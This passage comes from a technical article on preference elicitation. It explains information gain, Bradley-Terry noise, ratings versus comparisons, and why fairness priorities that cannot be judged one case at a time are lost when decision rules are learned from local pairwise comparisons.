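| Average of these two | 0.130 bits | 0.143 bits |
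| Expected information gain | 0.870 bits | 0.021 bits |

For the trade-off question, 0.982 × log₂(1/0.982) is 0.026 and 0.018 × log₂(1/0.018) is 0.104, which add up to 0.130. Subtracting this from 1 gives a gain of 0.87 bits, about 40 times the gain from the single-feature question. Noise accounts for a similar amount of entropy in both, but the single-feature question yields less information because the learner already knows how the person will probably answer it.

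The remaining 0.02 bits come entirely from the person's mistakes. Someone who never erred would always pick the option higher on feature 1, whichever weights they had. Because of noise, the person in this example picks the lower one 2.4% of the time, and when they do, the probability that ω₁ is 0.3 rises from 50% to 98%.

A question with a 50% chance of either answer can still yield little information. If the options in the trade-off question differed by only 0.1 on each feature, the average chance would still be 50%, but the person would pick their favourite only 60% of the time, and the gain would fall to 0.03 bits. Houlsby and colleagues point out that methods that select questions only for their uncertain answers can keep choosing near-ties.

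Stanford uses a related measure called *Fisher information*, which describes how precisely one can estimate a parameter from an answer. For a single weight under Bradley-Terry, it is proportional to p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the options on that feature, where p is the chance of picking one of them. If the difference is fixed, the information is highest at p = 0.5. Making the difference one tenth as large while p stays the same reduces the information to one hundredth.

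BALD's gain also equals the expected fall in the entropy of the weights, as *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) derives. Calculating it that way is slow because the learner must simulate every possible answer to every candidate question and update its probabilities each time. The entropy of a two-way answer depends on only one probability, so the version above is much easier to compute. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, the learner draws 50 pairs at random, scores each with a sample of 50 plausible sets of weights, and asks about the pair with the highest gain. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) uses the same measure to learn how a decision maker weighs competing objectives from as few answers as possible.

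The gain from a question depends on what the learner has already asked. In the example above, repeating the trade-off question would add only another 0.09 bits, because the first answer gives most of the information that question can provide. Ideally, the learner would plan a whole set of questions together, but finding the best set is generally too hard to compute. BALD picks one question at a time, which Houlsby and colleagues say can come close to the best plan.

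### Predicting answers and recovering weights

BALD selects questions to learn the weights, regardless of how they will be used. It may therefore select questions that distinguish between two sets of weights that would lead to the same decisions. Ge and colleagues found that predicting a person's preferences can be much easier than recovering the weights behind them. How hard each task is depends on the noise and on who chooses the pairs.

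Without noise, prediction is easy even if the learner cannot choose the pairs, because it only has to do well on the kind of pairs it has seen. Halving the acceptable error rate roughly doubles the number of answers needed. If one option in every pair is better on every feature, the learner can predict every choice and still learn nothing about the weights. Ge and colleagues use such pairs to prove that recovering the weights can be impossible however many answers the learner has.

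Noise in a person's answers can make their preferences harder to predict. A prediction counts as correct here if it matches the person's true preference, not the noisy answer. If every pair is so close that the person answers almost at random, the number of answers needed can grow exponentially as the acceptable error shrinks. Prediction becomes manageable again if the features are spread out enough to make near-ties rare.

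Noise of a known form, however, can make the weights easier to recover. In the source where one option is always better, mistakes that follow the Bradley-Terry model carry some information about the weights, as they did for the single-feature question. Halving the error in the estimated weights takes about four times as many answers, if the pairs vary enough in every direction. If two features always differed by the same amount, for example, the answers would show their combined weight but not how it was divided between them.

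A learner that builds its own pairs can recover the weights with or without noise. Without noise, it can use a binary search, where each question roughly halves the range left for one weight, so each extra decimal place takes three or four questions per weight. With noise, the learner repeats each question and takes the majority answer. It needs more repeats as the search nears the true weights, because the options become nearly equal in value and the answers approach 50–50.

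| Conditions | Predicting preferences | Recovering weights |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cannot choose the pairs, no noise | Easy | Can be impossible |
| Learner cannot choose the pairs, Bradley-Terry noise | Easy if near-ties are rare | Easy if the pairs vary in every direction |
| Learner builds the pairs, no noise | Easy | Easy |
| Learner builds the pairs, Bradley-Terry noise | Easy if near-ties are rare | Easy with repeated questions |

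"Easy" here means that the number of answers needed grows at a manageable rate with the number of features and the precision required. The results for learners that build their own pairs assume that the learner can produce an option with any combination of features. This is simple for imaginary patients described by a few traits but much harder for written replies.

Accurate weights guarantee good decisions. Flanigan and Si prove that if the absolute errors in the weights add up to no more than ε, the regret is at most 2ε. But regret can be low even when the weights are inaccurate, so they measure weight error and regret separately.

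### Asking for ratings instead

A comparison worked out from two ratings can't contain any information about a person's views that the ratings lack. This follows from the *data processing inequality*, which states that if B depends only on A, apart from unrelated randomness, then B cannot carry more information than A about anything else. For example, if a person rates one search result at 80 and another at 60, a researcher can work out that they consider the first more relevant, but that comparison no longer shows the 20-point gap. A rating from 0 to 100 also has many more possible values than a two-way answer, so it might seem that researchers should always ask for ratings.

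The inequality applies only when the researcher computes the comparison from the ratings. If the researcher shows someone both results and asks which is better, the answer is a new judgment with its own errors, which may be smaller than those in the ratings.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 100 workers for each task and randomly assigned each to give either numbers or comparisons. They turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error. Five tasks had correct answers. For the other two, rating advertising taglines and search results, "error" means how often workers disagreed with each other.

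| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, comparisons from numbers | Median time, comparisons | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
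| Taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors in six of the seven tasks and were faster in all of them. Only about 50 workers gave each kind of answer, so the differences of two to four percentage points may be due to chance, but the differences for circles and piano notes are larger. Most of the tasks test perception or knowledge. The two that ask for opinions are closer to questions about values, and comparisons had fewer errors in one and more in the other.

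This test ignored the size of the gaps between ratings, so Shah and colleagues also compared estimates that used the full numbers. They repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the true values for three of the tasks. Comparisons gave a much smaller average squared error than numbers for distances (0.168 against 0.330), a somewhat smaller one for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), and about the same for spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). Comparisons also recovered the order better in all three tasks. For distances, the match with the true order was 0.547 for comparisons and 0.085 for numbers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

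Their theory helps explain how one-bit answers can be as useful as ratings. If researchers spread the questions evenly, the total squared error in the estimated scores is inversely proportional to the number of answers and grows with the square of the number of items, for both ratings and comparisons. Which method is better therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is and how far apart the scores are, not on how many items or answers there are. The theory doesn't give the exact point at which one method becomes better than the other.

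### Which comparisons are informative together

A set of questions can be poor even if each question is informative. Suppose researchers want to score ten patients but can ask about only nine pairs, with the same number of answers for each pair. They could compare the patients in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on. To estimate the gap between the first and the tenth, the learner then has to add up nine estimated gaps, along with their errors. If the researchers instead compare one patient with each of the other nine, in a star, the learner never has to combine more than two estimates to get the gap between any two patients.

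If each comparison measures its gap with the same error variance v, and the errors are independent, the variance for the first and tenth patients is 9v in the chain. In the star it is at most 2v for any pair. Averaged over all 45 pairs, the variance is about 3.7v for the chain and 1.8v for the star. (This assumes that no pair is so lopsided that nearly everyone picks the same option, which would make its gap hard to measure.)

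Shah and colleagues prove that the chain's disadvantage grows with the number of items. The same happens when researchers compare items thoroughly within two groups but link the groups by a single pair. Comparing every pair works well, and so does comparing each item with a few others, as long as those comparisons mix the items widely. In three experiments with 140 workers each, comparing all the pairs generally gave the smallest errors and the chain the largest.

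Pukdee and colleagues extend this idea to learners that predict scores from features or with a neural network. They define the *connectivity* of a dataset by considering any two score functions, f and g, that the learner might choose:

connectivity = the smallest value, over all f and g, of E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g)

Δf and Δg are the score gaps the two functions give for a pair. The numerator measures how much the functions disagree, on average, about the pairs people compared. The denominator measures how much their scores differ across the options the learner will have to judge later. If connectivity is close to zero, two functions can agree on almost everything in the data but disagree about the options the learner will judge. When scores are weighted sums of features, high connectivity means that the compared pairs vary in every direction, which is the condition for recovering the weights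 from Bradley-Terry answers.

The other influence on learning is the *margin*, the true score gap between two options. If the learner's error in estimating a gap is smaller than the gap itself, it still gets the order right. An error of 0.6 does no harm when the true gap is 1, but it can reverse the order when the true gap is 0.2. Pukdee and colleagues combine the two influences in a guarantee that holds with high probability:

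share of pairs in the right order ≥ share with a margin of at least k − C / (k² × connectivity)

This is true for any positive k. C is larger for more flexible learners and shrinks with more answers. Doubling k cuts the error term to a quarter, but fewer pairs will have a margin that large.

Experiments tested these ideas on artificial data with 16 items and known scores. Spacing the scores evenly, without changing their order, made the learner more accurate, especially when it had few comparisons. Connectivity and accuracy were both low when the rejected options were mostly very low-scoring or very high-scoring. Choosing pairs to increase connectivity helped when the margins were large, but when they were small, the learner did poorly however well connected the comparisons were.

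Researchers can calculate connectivity from the pairs in a dataset, although Pukdee and colleagues say it is still unclear how best to improve it in practice. Margins are harder to check because they depend on the scores researchers are trying to learn.

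## Priorities that cannot be judged one case at a time

Collecting more answers and choosing better questions help only if a person can judge each case on its own. Score models rely on this assumption, but under a priority such as sharing fairly, the right choice in one case can depend on the outcomes the rule produces in the others.

### The projection gap

Flanigan and Si measure this dependence by changing a rule in one place. Take any decision rule F, which they call the *background rule*, and keep everything it does outside case x. Set its output in case x to y and work out how well the resulting rule serves priority j. Then set the output to y′ and do the same. The difference is the *projection gap*:

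Δⱼ(F) = uⱼ(F[x→y]) − uⱼ(F[x→y′])

F[x→y] is the rule that chooses y in case x and otherwise copies F, and uⱼ is the value that priority j gives to a rule. If uⱼ(F[x→y]) is greater than uⱼ(F[x→y′]), the priority favours y over y′ in case x, given F's choices in all other cases. If it is smaller, the priority favours y′, and if the two are equal, the priority gives no reason to choose one over the other.

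In a local comparison, the person sees x, y and y′ but not the background rule F, so what matters is how the gap varies across all possible background rules.

| At a given question, a priority is | if the gap |
|---|---|
| perfectly separable | is the same number under every background rule |
| separable | has the same sign under every background rule |
| inseparable | is positive under some background rule and negative under another |
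| perfectly inseparable | is δ under exactly half of the background rules and −δ under the other half, for some positive δ |

A priority that meets one of these conditions at every question has that property outright.

Suppose someone wants to help their sister, and one good is worth 1 to her but a second adds only 0.4. The gap for giving her a good is then 1 if the background rule gives her nothing else and 0.4 if it gives her another good. This priority is separable but not perfectly separable, because the background changes how much the good matters but never makes it better to give it to someone else.

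The formula chosen for a priority can also determine whether the gap in one case depends on the background. If "save the most people" means the fraction of cases in which a car spares the larger group, the gap for sparing the larger group is the probability of that case, whatever the background. Flanigan and Si mention a stricter version, which is worth 1 if the rule spares the larger group in every case and 0 otherwise. The gap is then 1 if the background rule spares the larger group in all the other cases, and 0 if it doesn't. The stricter version never favours the smaller group, so it isn't inseparable, but under most backgrounds it gives no reason to prefer sparing either group.

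### Two recipients again

The example with two recipients and two goods shows how far a verdict can swing. Flanigan and Si call the priority of sharing fairly *egalitarianism*, and their general formula for it is

u_egal(F) = 2 × minᵢ E[vᵢ(x, F(x))]

where vᵢ(x, F(x)) is recipient i's benefit in case x, E is the average over cases, weighted by how often they occur, and minᵢ selects the recipient with the lowest average. The 2 only makes the numbers convenient. As before, the value is 1 for ab and ba and 0 for aa and bb.

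The question is whether a, the person's sister, or b should get the first good.

| Background rule | Rule if a gets the first good | Rule if b gets it | Gap for egalitarianism | Gap for "protect my family" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | aa | ba | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 |
| ab | ab | bb | 1 − 0 = +1 | 0.5 − 0 = +0.5 |
| ba | aa | ba | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 |
| bb | ab | bb | 1 − 0 = +1 | 0.5 − 0 = +0.5 |

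A question about the first good replaces the background rule's choice for that good, so only the rule's choice for the second good matters. Egalitarianism favours giving the first good to whichever of a and b does not get the second, with equal strength in either case. Two of the four background rules give the second good to a, and the other two give it to b. The same pattern holds when the question is about the second good, so egalitarianism is perfectly inseparable here, with δ = 1. "Protect my family" favours a by 0.5 in every row, so it is perfectly separable.

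Someone who cares only about equality has no basis for answering this question as it stands, so a learner can infer little from their answer about how much equality matters to them.

With equally common and equally valuable goods, egalitarianism is perfectly inseparable whenever the number of goods is even, but not when it is odd. With four goods, the gap for giving one of them to a is +0.5 if b gets most of the other three and −0.5 if a does. With three goods, the gap is +2/3 if b gets both of the others, −2/3 if a does, and 0 if they are split. The positive and negative gaps still cancel on average, but egalitarianism no longer meets the definition, because half of the backgrounds give no reason either way.

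### Why a score cannot represent equality

Perfect separability is necessary and sufficient for a score model. Flanigan and Si prove this by turning one rule into another, one case at a time. If every gap is the same whatever the background, each change adds a fixed amount, and the order of the changes doesn't matter. The final rule's value is the starting rule's value plus one amount for each changed case, and those amounts can serve as scores. Conversely, if a rule's value is a sum of scores, changing one case leaves the other terms unchanged, so the gap can't depend on them.

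Going from bb to aa means moving two goods from b to a. For "protect my family", each move adds 0.5, so the value rises from 0 to 1. For egalitarianism, the first move adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, whichever good moves first. No fixed score for giving a particular good to a can therefore be right, because the effect depends on whether the other good has already moved.

With two cases and two outputs, there is a quick test for a perfectly separable priority:

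u(aa) + u(bb) = u(ab) + u(ba)

For "protect my family", both sides equal 1. For egalitarianism, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2.

### Proportionality and equal treatment

*Proportionality* is the priority that each group should get a certain share of the total benefit. Flanigan and Si formalise it as

u_prop(F) = −Σ (s_g(F) − α_g)²

The sum runs over the groups g. s_g(F) is the fraction of cases in which the rule gives the good to a member of group g, and α_g is the share that group ought to get. A rule that gives every group that share has a value of 0, and any deviation makes the value negative. The same formula can measure how evenly a rule distributes harms, such as deaths in unavoidable accidents.

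A share is defined over several cases, so one case can't show whether a rule meets its target. If a and b should each get half of the two goods, the rules ab and ba, which give one good to each, have a value of 0, while aa and bb have a value of −0.5. The gap between giving a good to a and giving it to b is then +0.5 if b gets the other good and −0.5 if a does, so proportionality is perfectly inseparable. If the target for a is 60%, the values are −0.02 for ab and ba, −0.32 for aa and −0.72 for bb. The gap is then +0.70 if b gets the other good and −0.30 if a does. It still changes sign, but the two gaps differ in size, so proportionality is inseparable but not perfectly so.

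*Equal treatment* requires a rule to treat counterparts alike. Let C be a list of pairs of cases, x and x′, that differ only in a protected characteristic of otherwise comparable people. Then

u_eq(F) = (1/|C|) Σ 1{F(x′) = η(F(x))}

|C| is the number of pairs on the list, η translates each output in x into the matching output in x′, and 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it isn't. The value is the fraction of pairs that the rule treats alike.

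Suppose patients a and a′ differ only in their ethnic group. In one case, a kidney can go to a or to a third patient, b. In the other, it can go to a′ or b. The rule treats a and a′ equally if each gets the kidney or if b gets it both times. The gap for choosing a over b is therefore +1 if a′ gets the kidney in the other case and −1 if b does. So whether equal treatment favours a or b depends only on the outcome of the other case. Success for a′ counts in a's favour, whereas under egalitarianism, success elsewhere counts against a recipient.

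The priority "protect my family" does not involve comparing cases. If y goes to a relative and y′ doesn't, the gap between them is the probability of case x, which does not depend on the background rule.

Flanigan and Si cite research on fairness as evidence that people care about distributions and consistent procedures. Their proofs show what follows if someone holds such a priority. They don't establish how many of the people who take part in kidney surveys or rate chatbot replies hold one strongly, which is an empirical question.

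### When egalitarianism depends on the background

Flanigan and Si prove that egalitarianism is inseparable at every question under fairly mild conditions. The conditions are that each case offers one good to one of two recipients, there are at least three recipients, and every pair of them has some chance of coming up for every good. Recipients must also benefit if and only if they get a good.

When the question is whether a or b should get a certain good, the proof constructs one background rule under which egalitarianism favours a and another under which it favours b. The first rule gives a nothing in any other case, while everyone else gets something at least once. If a doesn't get this good either, a ends up with nothing and the egalitarian value is 0. If a gets it, everyone has something and the value is positive, so egalitarianism favours a. Swapping a and b produces the second rule.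 A third recipient guarantees enough other cases to build these rules, though the two-good example shows that two recipients can be enough.

The result can fail when the choice makes no difference to whoever is worst off. Flanigan and Si describe a system that allocates aid to one of two sets of people. One person appears in few cases, and is therefore likely to be the worst off, but belongs to both sets whenever they appear. They receive the same aid whichever set the rule chooses, so egalitarian concern for them does not favor either set.

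Large existing inequalities can also remove the dependence. Suppose that b, in the two-good example, already receives a benefit of 3 in every case from another source. Then a would average only 1 even with both goods, so a is worse off under all four rules. The gap for giving either good to a is +1 whatever happens to the other good. Egalitarianism becomes separable and leads to the same choices as "protect my family". The theorem excludes this situation by assuming that nobody benefits without getting a good, but such cases may be common in practice. Small grants in a very unequal city can't change who is poor, so an egalitarian could reasonably judge each application by asking which applicant has less. The dependence is strongest when the system determines how well people fare, as when a food bank supplies most of what its recipients get.

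### Linked votes

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in referendums. *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?* (Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker) considers ballots where voters can only choose yes or no on each of several related propositions. A voter's preferred outcome on one proposal may depend on the outcomes of others, which *The potential of iterative voting to solve the separability problem* (Bowman, Hodge and Yu, 2014) calls the *separability problem*. Money is an obvious cause, and *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections* (Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats, 2011) is about voters who worry about the total cost.

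Suppose a town with three voters holds a referendum on a swimming pool, a library and a sports hall. All three rank building everything last, because taxes would rise sharply. Ann's favourite combination is the pool and the library, Ben's is the pool and the sports hall, and Cara's is the library and the sports hall.

| | Pool | Library | Sports hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | no | yes |
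| Cara | no | yes | yes |
| Result | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 |

If the voters all vote for their favourite combinations, the town builds the library, the sports hall and the pool, which is everyone's last choice. Ann wants the pool if the library passes and the sports hall fails, but not if both pass. Her projection gap for the pool, with the other two results as the background, is therefore positive in one case and negative in the other.

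Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that majority votes on separate issues can select a combination that is every voter's last choice, and they report a similar paradox from an internet vote. A result that bad requires some voters to have linked preferences, where what they want on one issue depends on the outcome of another. If every preference were separable, the majority on any issue would prefer the actual result to the same result with that issue decided the other way, so the actual result couldn't be their last choice.

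Bad results can also occur without linked preferences. Suppose each of the three voters gains 1 from each building they want and loses 3 from the one they don't, whatever else the town builds. The votes are the same as before, and each voter ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, which is worse than if the town had built nothing. This problem comes from adding up different people's votes, so it would not arise for a learner studying one person.

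For the same reason, the best-known real example is weak evidence of linked preferences. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) describes a Californian ballot on which no voter was on the winning side of every proposition. With many propositions, this can easily happen by chance. If 20 propositions each win 60% of the vote and people decide on each independently, about one voter in 27,000 will be on the winning side of them all.

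Separability rules out most possible rankings. Three yes-or-no proposals have eight possible combined results, which a voter can rank in 40,320 ways without ties. In only 384 of these rankings, or just under 1%, does the voter's preference on each proposal stay the same whatever happens to the other two. Real preferences aren't a random draw from the possible rankings, so this figure is weak evidence of how often voters have linked preferences.

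Researchers have proposed several remedies, most of which let voters take more of the overall result into account. Brams and colleagues discuss letting people vote directly for combinations, but ten proposals would produce 1,024 combinations. Bowman and colleagues propose repeated rounds in which voters can revise their votes after seeing the previous result. Lacy and Niou examine voting on sets of proposals, sequential voting, and vote-trading. They find that sequential voting and vote-trading both prevent the selection of a combination that everyone ranks last. In the example, if all three voters know that the pool and the library have passed when they vote on the sports hall, they will all reject it.

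Committee elections raise the same issue. Flanigan and Si cite Lang and Xia (2016), where separability means that a voter's preference about one candidate doesn't depend on who else wins. A voter who wants both halves of a city to have a seat violates separability, as does one who thinks two good candidates would quarrel if they served together.

A voter is still in a better position than someone answering local comparisons. Ann can see all three proposals and vote for a combination, even if she can't control what the others do. If the two recipients and two goods appeared on a single ballot, an egalitarian could write a for the first good and b for the second. People in a typical survey see cases one at a time, and the finished rule will apply to many cases they never see, so they would struggle to coordinate their answers in this way. Flanigan and Si know of no earlier paper that formally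 describes this problem for the design of decision rules. The closest they found is a 2024 paper by Shirali and colleagues on dividing goods fairly, which remarks in passing that ordinary utilities can't express a dislike of inequality.

### Attributes that depend on each other

A third version of the problem arises within a single outcome. *Multi-attribute utility theory* describes an outcome by its attributes, such as the price, size and engine of a rental car, and assigns a utility to every combination. The simplest model adds up one term per attribute. This is correct only under *additive independence*, which means the person is indifferent between any two lotteries in which each value of each attribute has the same probability, however the values are combined.

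Suppose one lottery offers a 50% chance of a cheap, large car and a 50% chance of an expensive, small one. A second offers a 50% chance of a cheap, small car and a 50% chance of an expensive, large one. Both give a 50% chance of a low price and a 50% chance of a large car. Someone who prefers the second lottery because they dread paying a lot for a small car does not have an additive utility function.

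The condition is the same as the quick test for two goods. A coin toss between rules aa and bb gives each good a 50% chance of going to a, and so does a coin toss between ab and ba. The average value for "protect my family" is 0.5 under both coin tosses, while the average value for egalitarianism is 0 under the first and 1 under the second.

A weaker condition, *utility independence*, requires only that a person's preferences between lotteries over one attribute stay the same when the other attributes are fixed at different levels. The other attributes can make this one matter more or less but can't reverse the preference, much like the priority of helping a sister who benefits less from a second good. In *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, Ha and Haddawy (2013) explain that if the condition holds for each of n attributes separately, but not for groups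 of them, the analyst may need as many as 2ⁿ − 1 constants to combine the separate scales. That is 7 for three attributes and 1,023 for ten. They report that analysts usually give up on this model when there are more than three attributes, and suspect that many assume stronger independence even when the evidence is against it.

*Generalized additive models* are a compromise. They add up terms for small groups of attributes, and the groups can overlap. Suppose that air conditioning is a drain on a small engine, and that an automatic gearbox suits a large one, but that gearbox and air conditioning don't affect each other. The utility of a car is then

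u = u₁(gearbox, engine) + u₂(engine, air conditioning) + u₃(colour)

The overlap makes the individual terms hard to interpret. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) shows that utility can "flow" from one term to another through a shared attribute. Suppose u₁ is 10 for an automatic with a small engine and 5 for an automatic with a large one. If we subtract 5 from u₁ for every small engine, add 5 for every large engine, and make the opposite changes to u₂, every car keeps the same total utility. But u₁ is now 5 for the automatic with the small engine and 10 for the one with the large engine. The order within u₁ therefore doesn't show which engine the person prefers.

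### Asking about a few attributes at a time

Braziunas and Boutilier get round this by controlling what the person holds fixed. For the car, their procedure works as follows.

1. Choose a reference car, such as a white manual with a small engine and no air conditioning.
2. Pick one group, such as gearbox and engine. Fix at its reference level every other attribute that shares a group with either of them. Here that means no air conditioning. The colour can be anything, as long as it doesn't change between the options.
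3. Find the best and worst combinations of gearbox and engine under this condition, say automatic with large and manual with small. These are the *anchors*, with local values of 1 and 0.
4. Take another combination, such as automatic with small. Ask at what probability p the person would be indifferent between having it for certain and a gamble that gives the best combination with probability p and the worst otherwise. Its local value is p.
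5. Repeat this for the remaining combinations, and then for the other groups.

Holding the air conditioning fixed prevents value from shifting between u₁ and u₂. The colour term is the same on both sides and cancels, so the person can ignore it. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), Braziunas and Boutilier offer easier versions of the fourth step. One asks whether the person prefers the combination to a gamble with a stated probability, and another asks which of two combinations the person prefers. They argue for such questions because people find it hard to consider more than five or six attributes at once.

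The local scales all run from 0 to 1, and the answers don't show how much a full step on one is worth on another. Suppose two people both give a local value of 1 to a white car and 0 to a black one, and both place an automatic with a small engine at 0.6. One would pay a lot for the right colour, while the other hardly cares about it. Their local answers are identical, but they may disagree about whether to take a black car with a better engine.

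Only questions about complete cars can settle this. For each group of attributes, the researcher describes a car with that group at its best and everything else at its reference level, asks how it compares with a gamble between the best and worst cars overall, then repeats the question with the group at its worst. With m groups, this takes 2m questions, or m if the reference car is also the worst one. A model that treats every attribute separately requires the same kind of questions, with one group per attribute.

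Braziunas and Boutilier tested a version of their first procedure on a car rental problem with 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible configurations. The model had 13 groups, none with more than five attributes, and 378 numbers to learn. Asking the local questions with the highest expected improvement to the final decision reduced the error by at least half after 50 questions, while random local questions reduced it by at most 20% after 100. The answers came from simulated users who made no mistakes, and the program started with the utilities of the anchors and the correct attribute groups. Braziunas and Boutilier consider finding the right groups for a real person a priority for further work.

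### Two meanings of "local"

Braziunas and Boutilier call a question local when it concerns a few attributes of one outcome. For decision rules, a pairwise comparison is local when it concerns one case, even if it describes everything about the two patients or replies in that case. Someone can compare two fully described patients without knowing anything about who gets the other kidneys.

The two meanings share a structure, because a decision rule can be treated as one very long outcome with an attribute for every case and the rule's output in that case as the attribute's level. Perfect separability then means that the rule's value is additive across these attributes. But Braziunas and Boutilier tell the person the levels of all the attributes that could affect the answer, while an ordinary local comparison doesn't specify the rule's outputs in the other cases.

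The three inseparable priorities differ in how much of the background a person would need to judge one case. Equal treatment is a generalized additive model with small groups, because its formula adds up terms that each involve two cases. A person judging one case therefore needs to know only what the rule does in that case's counterparts.

Under proportionality, the right decision in each case depends on all the others. Each group's share is a sum over all the cases, and squaring it produces a term for every pair of cases. Holding only a few other cases fixed is therefore not enough to judge one. The person needs to know the total share that each group gets across all the other cases, but not the individual decisions behind it.

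Egalitarianism can't always be broken down even into pairs. With four equal goods and two recipients, suppose we add the values of all the rules under which recipient a gets an even number of goods, and subtract the values of those under which a gets an odd number. If each rule's value were a sum of terms that each depend on at most three of the goods, the result would be zero, because reassigning a good that a term doesn't depend on flips the term's sign in the total but leaves its value the same. Under egalitarianism, the six rules that split the goods equally have a value of 1, the eight that split them three to one have a value of 0.5, and the two that give everything to one recipient have a value of 0. The result is 6 − 4 + 0 = 2, so at least one term must depend on all four goods at once.

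## How a learner loses or misreads these priorities

An egalitarian asked which of two people should get a good has to pick one, even if the question leaves out who gets the other goods. Flanigan and Si add a step to their model to represent how a person handles this missing information, then work out what a learner would conclude from the answers.

### Combining verdicts over background rules

In each case, each priority has one projection gap for every background rule. To answer, the person must combine these gaps into a single number for how strongly the priority favours y over y′. Flanigan and Si call a method of doing this a *rule aggregator*. It might take the average gap, the median or the largest. Nobody could do this deliberately for the 268 million possible rules in the kidney survey, so it makes more sense to treat the aggregator as a description of people's answers than of their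 thoughts.

Flanigan and Si leave open how the gaps are combined into one number, but they impose two conditions. First, the result depends only on which gaps are in the list, not on their order. A gap of +1 counts the same whichever background rule it came from, so the person in effect treats all background rules alike. Second, if the gap is the same under every background rule, say 0.5, the combined number is also 0.5.

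The person then adds up the evidence for each option separately:

evidence for y = sum over j of ωⱼ × [φ(gaps for y over y′)]₊

evidence for y′ = sum over j of ωⱼ × [φ(gaps for y′ over y)]₊

φ is the rule aggregator, and the brackets with a plus sign turn negative numbers into 0, so a priority that opposes an option adds nothing to its evidence. To get the chance of picking y, subtract the second sum from the first, multiply by β and apply the link function.

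In this model, people combine background rules first and priorities second. Flanigan and Si choose this order because the reverse would require a separate tally for every background rule, instead of one for each priority. Someone who takes averages gets the same difference in either order. The full model also allows people to be undecided, but Flanigan and Si exclude this to study inseparable priorities on their own.

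### Score models as a special case

Scores can represent perfectly separable priorities and no others. Flanigan and Si can therefore match every score model with a person who always decides and has only perfectly separable priorities, and every such person with a score model. The model and the person give the same answers with the same probabilities, and the same rule is best for both in any set of rules the learner might consider.

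A score model can be expressed in terms of priorities by giving the person a single priority with a weight of 1, whose value for a rule F is the sum of V(x,F(x)) over all cases. This priority is perfectly separable, so the aggregator returns the score gap V(x,y) − V(x,y′), and the link function turns that gap into the same choice probability as in the score model.

To get from priorities to scores, pick any background rule F₀ and define

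V(x,y) = sum over j of ωⱼ × uⱼ(F₀[x→y])

The difference between two of these scores is the weighted sum of the gaps, which doesn't depend on the choice of F₀. For "protect my family" in the example with two goods, starting from bb gives the first good a score of 0.5 if it goes to a, the sister, and 0 if it goes to b. Starting from aa gives scores of 1 and 0.5, so the gap is 0.5 both times.

The theorem leaves open the possibility that a score model can fit the answers of people with inseparable priorities. Their answers may be identical to those of someone with perfectly separable priorities, in which case the learner can't tell from the data that it has the wrong kind of model.

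### Why a perfectly inseparable priority leaves no trace

This is certain to happen if a person's only inseparable priorities are perfectly inseparable ones. The proof takes four steps.

1. At any question, half of the priority's gaps for y over y′ are δ and the other half are −δ.
2. Swapping the two options reverses the sign of every gap. Half are now −δ and the other half are δ, so the list contains the same numbers as before.
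3. Order does not matter to the aggregator, so it returns the same number for y over y′ as for y′ over y.
4. The priority therefore adds the same amount to the evidence for each option, and this amount drops out when the person subtracts one from the other.

The amount is 0 for someone who takes averages and δ times the weight for someone who takes the largest gap. The second person has a strong reason for each option, but the reasons cancel.

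A perfectly inseparable priority affects the answers only by taking up some of the total weight, which leaves less for the other priorities and makes their combined gaps smaller. But the learner can estimate only β multiplied by the gap, so it can't detect this effect if a larger β offsets the smaller gaps. The four people in this table all choose their sister with the same probability.

| Weight on sharing fairly | Weight on family | Gap in favour of the sister | β | Chance of choosing her |
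|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 8 | 88% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 40 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 400 | 88% |

These answers are consistent with any weight on fair sharing from 0 up to but not including 1. No learner can recover the weight from local comparisons, even with unlimited answers and a full list of the person's priorities. Flanigan and Si prove this for every perfectly inseparable priority and every link function. The result also holds for other ways of combining priorities, as long as adding one priority doesn't change how the rest trade off against each other.

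The result depends on β being unknown. If the learner knew that β was 40, a choice share of 88% would imply a gap of 0.05 and a weight of 0.1 on family, which leaves 0.9 for something else. But the learner would have to estimate β from evidence other than these comparisons, and a person may be more consistent on one subject than on another.

The learner would get no sign that a priority is missing. If the remaining priorities are perfectly separable, some score model fits the answers exactly, and standard fitting methods will find it given enough data. The log-odds add up as they should, so the answers also pass the check for a single underlying score.

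### What the loss costs

Suppose the person gives fair sharing a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1. If the learner detects only the family priority, it will choose the rule that best serves family.

| Rule | Value the learner sees | True weighted total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| ab | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| ba | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 |
| bb | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

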